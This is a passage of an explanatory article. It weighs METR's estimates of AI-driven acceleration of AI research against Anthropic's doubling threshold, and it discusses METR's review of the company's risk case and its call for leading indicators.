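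| 1.4 times, with other companies' models in the baseline | 1.32 times | No | No |
| 2 times, the main estimate | 1.8 times | Just | No |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | Yes | Yes |

The policy's wording supports the third column, since it requires first that the total has doubled and then that AI is substantially responsible. On that reading, METR's main estimate is right at the threshold. If AI alone had to produce the doubling, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times. The choice of baseline matters even more, since the estimate of 1.4 times is well below a doubling on either reading. The threshold also concerns capabilities as a whole, while METR measured well-defined tasks, where AI may improve faster than it does in general.

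So METR's figures neither show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold nor rule it out. In February, under an older version of the threshold, Anthropic had already written that confidently ruling the capability out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the company's case for the models of that time, raised more than two dozen questions, and noted how much of the case relied on evidence the public couldn't see. METR asked for better staff surveys and more leading indicators, meaning signs that appear before progress speeds up. The review had some effect, since METR (2026) updated it to reflect changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public report.

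Leading indicators matter because a doubled pace takes time to confirm. If a developer needs six months of results to be sure, it will have made a year's worth of normal progress before it decides. Following the cautious rule in full is burdensome, because a company with a clear lead that declared the threshold crossed might have to delay its next model. Some of the other consequences are much less burdensome, such as an external review of the evidence with few redactions, which could begin as soon as the upper end of a credible estimate passes twice the normal pace.
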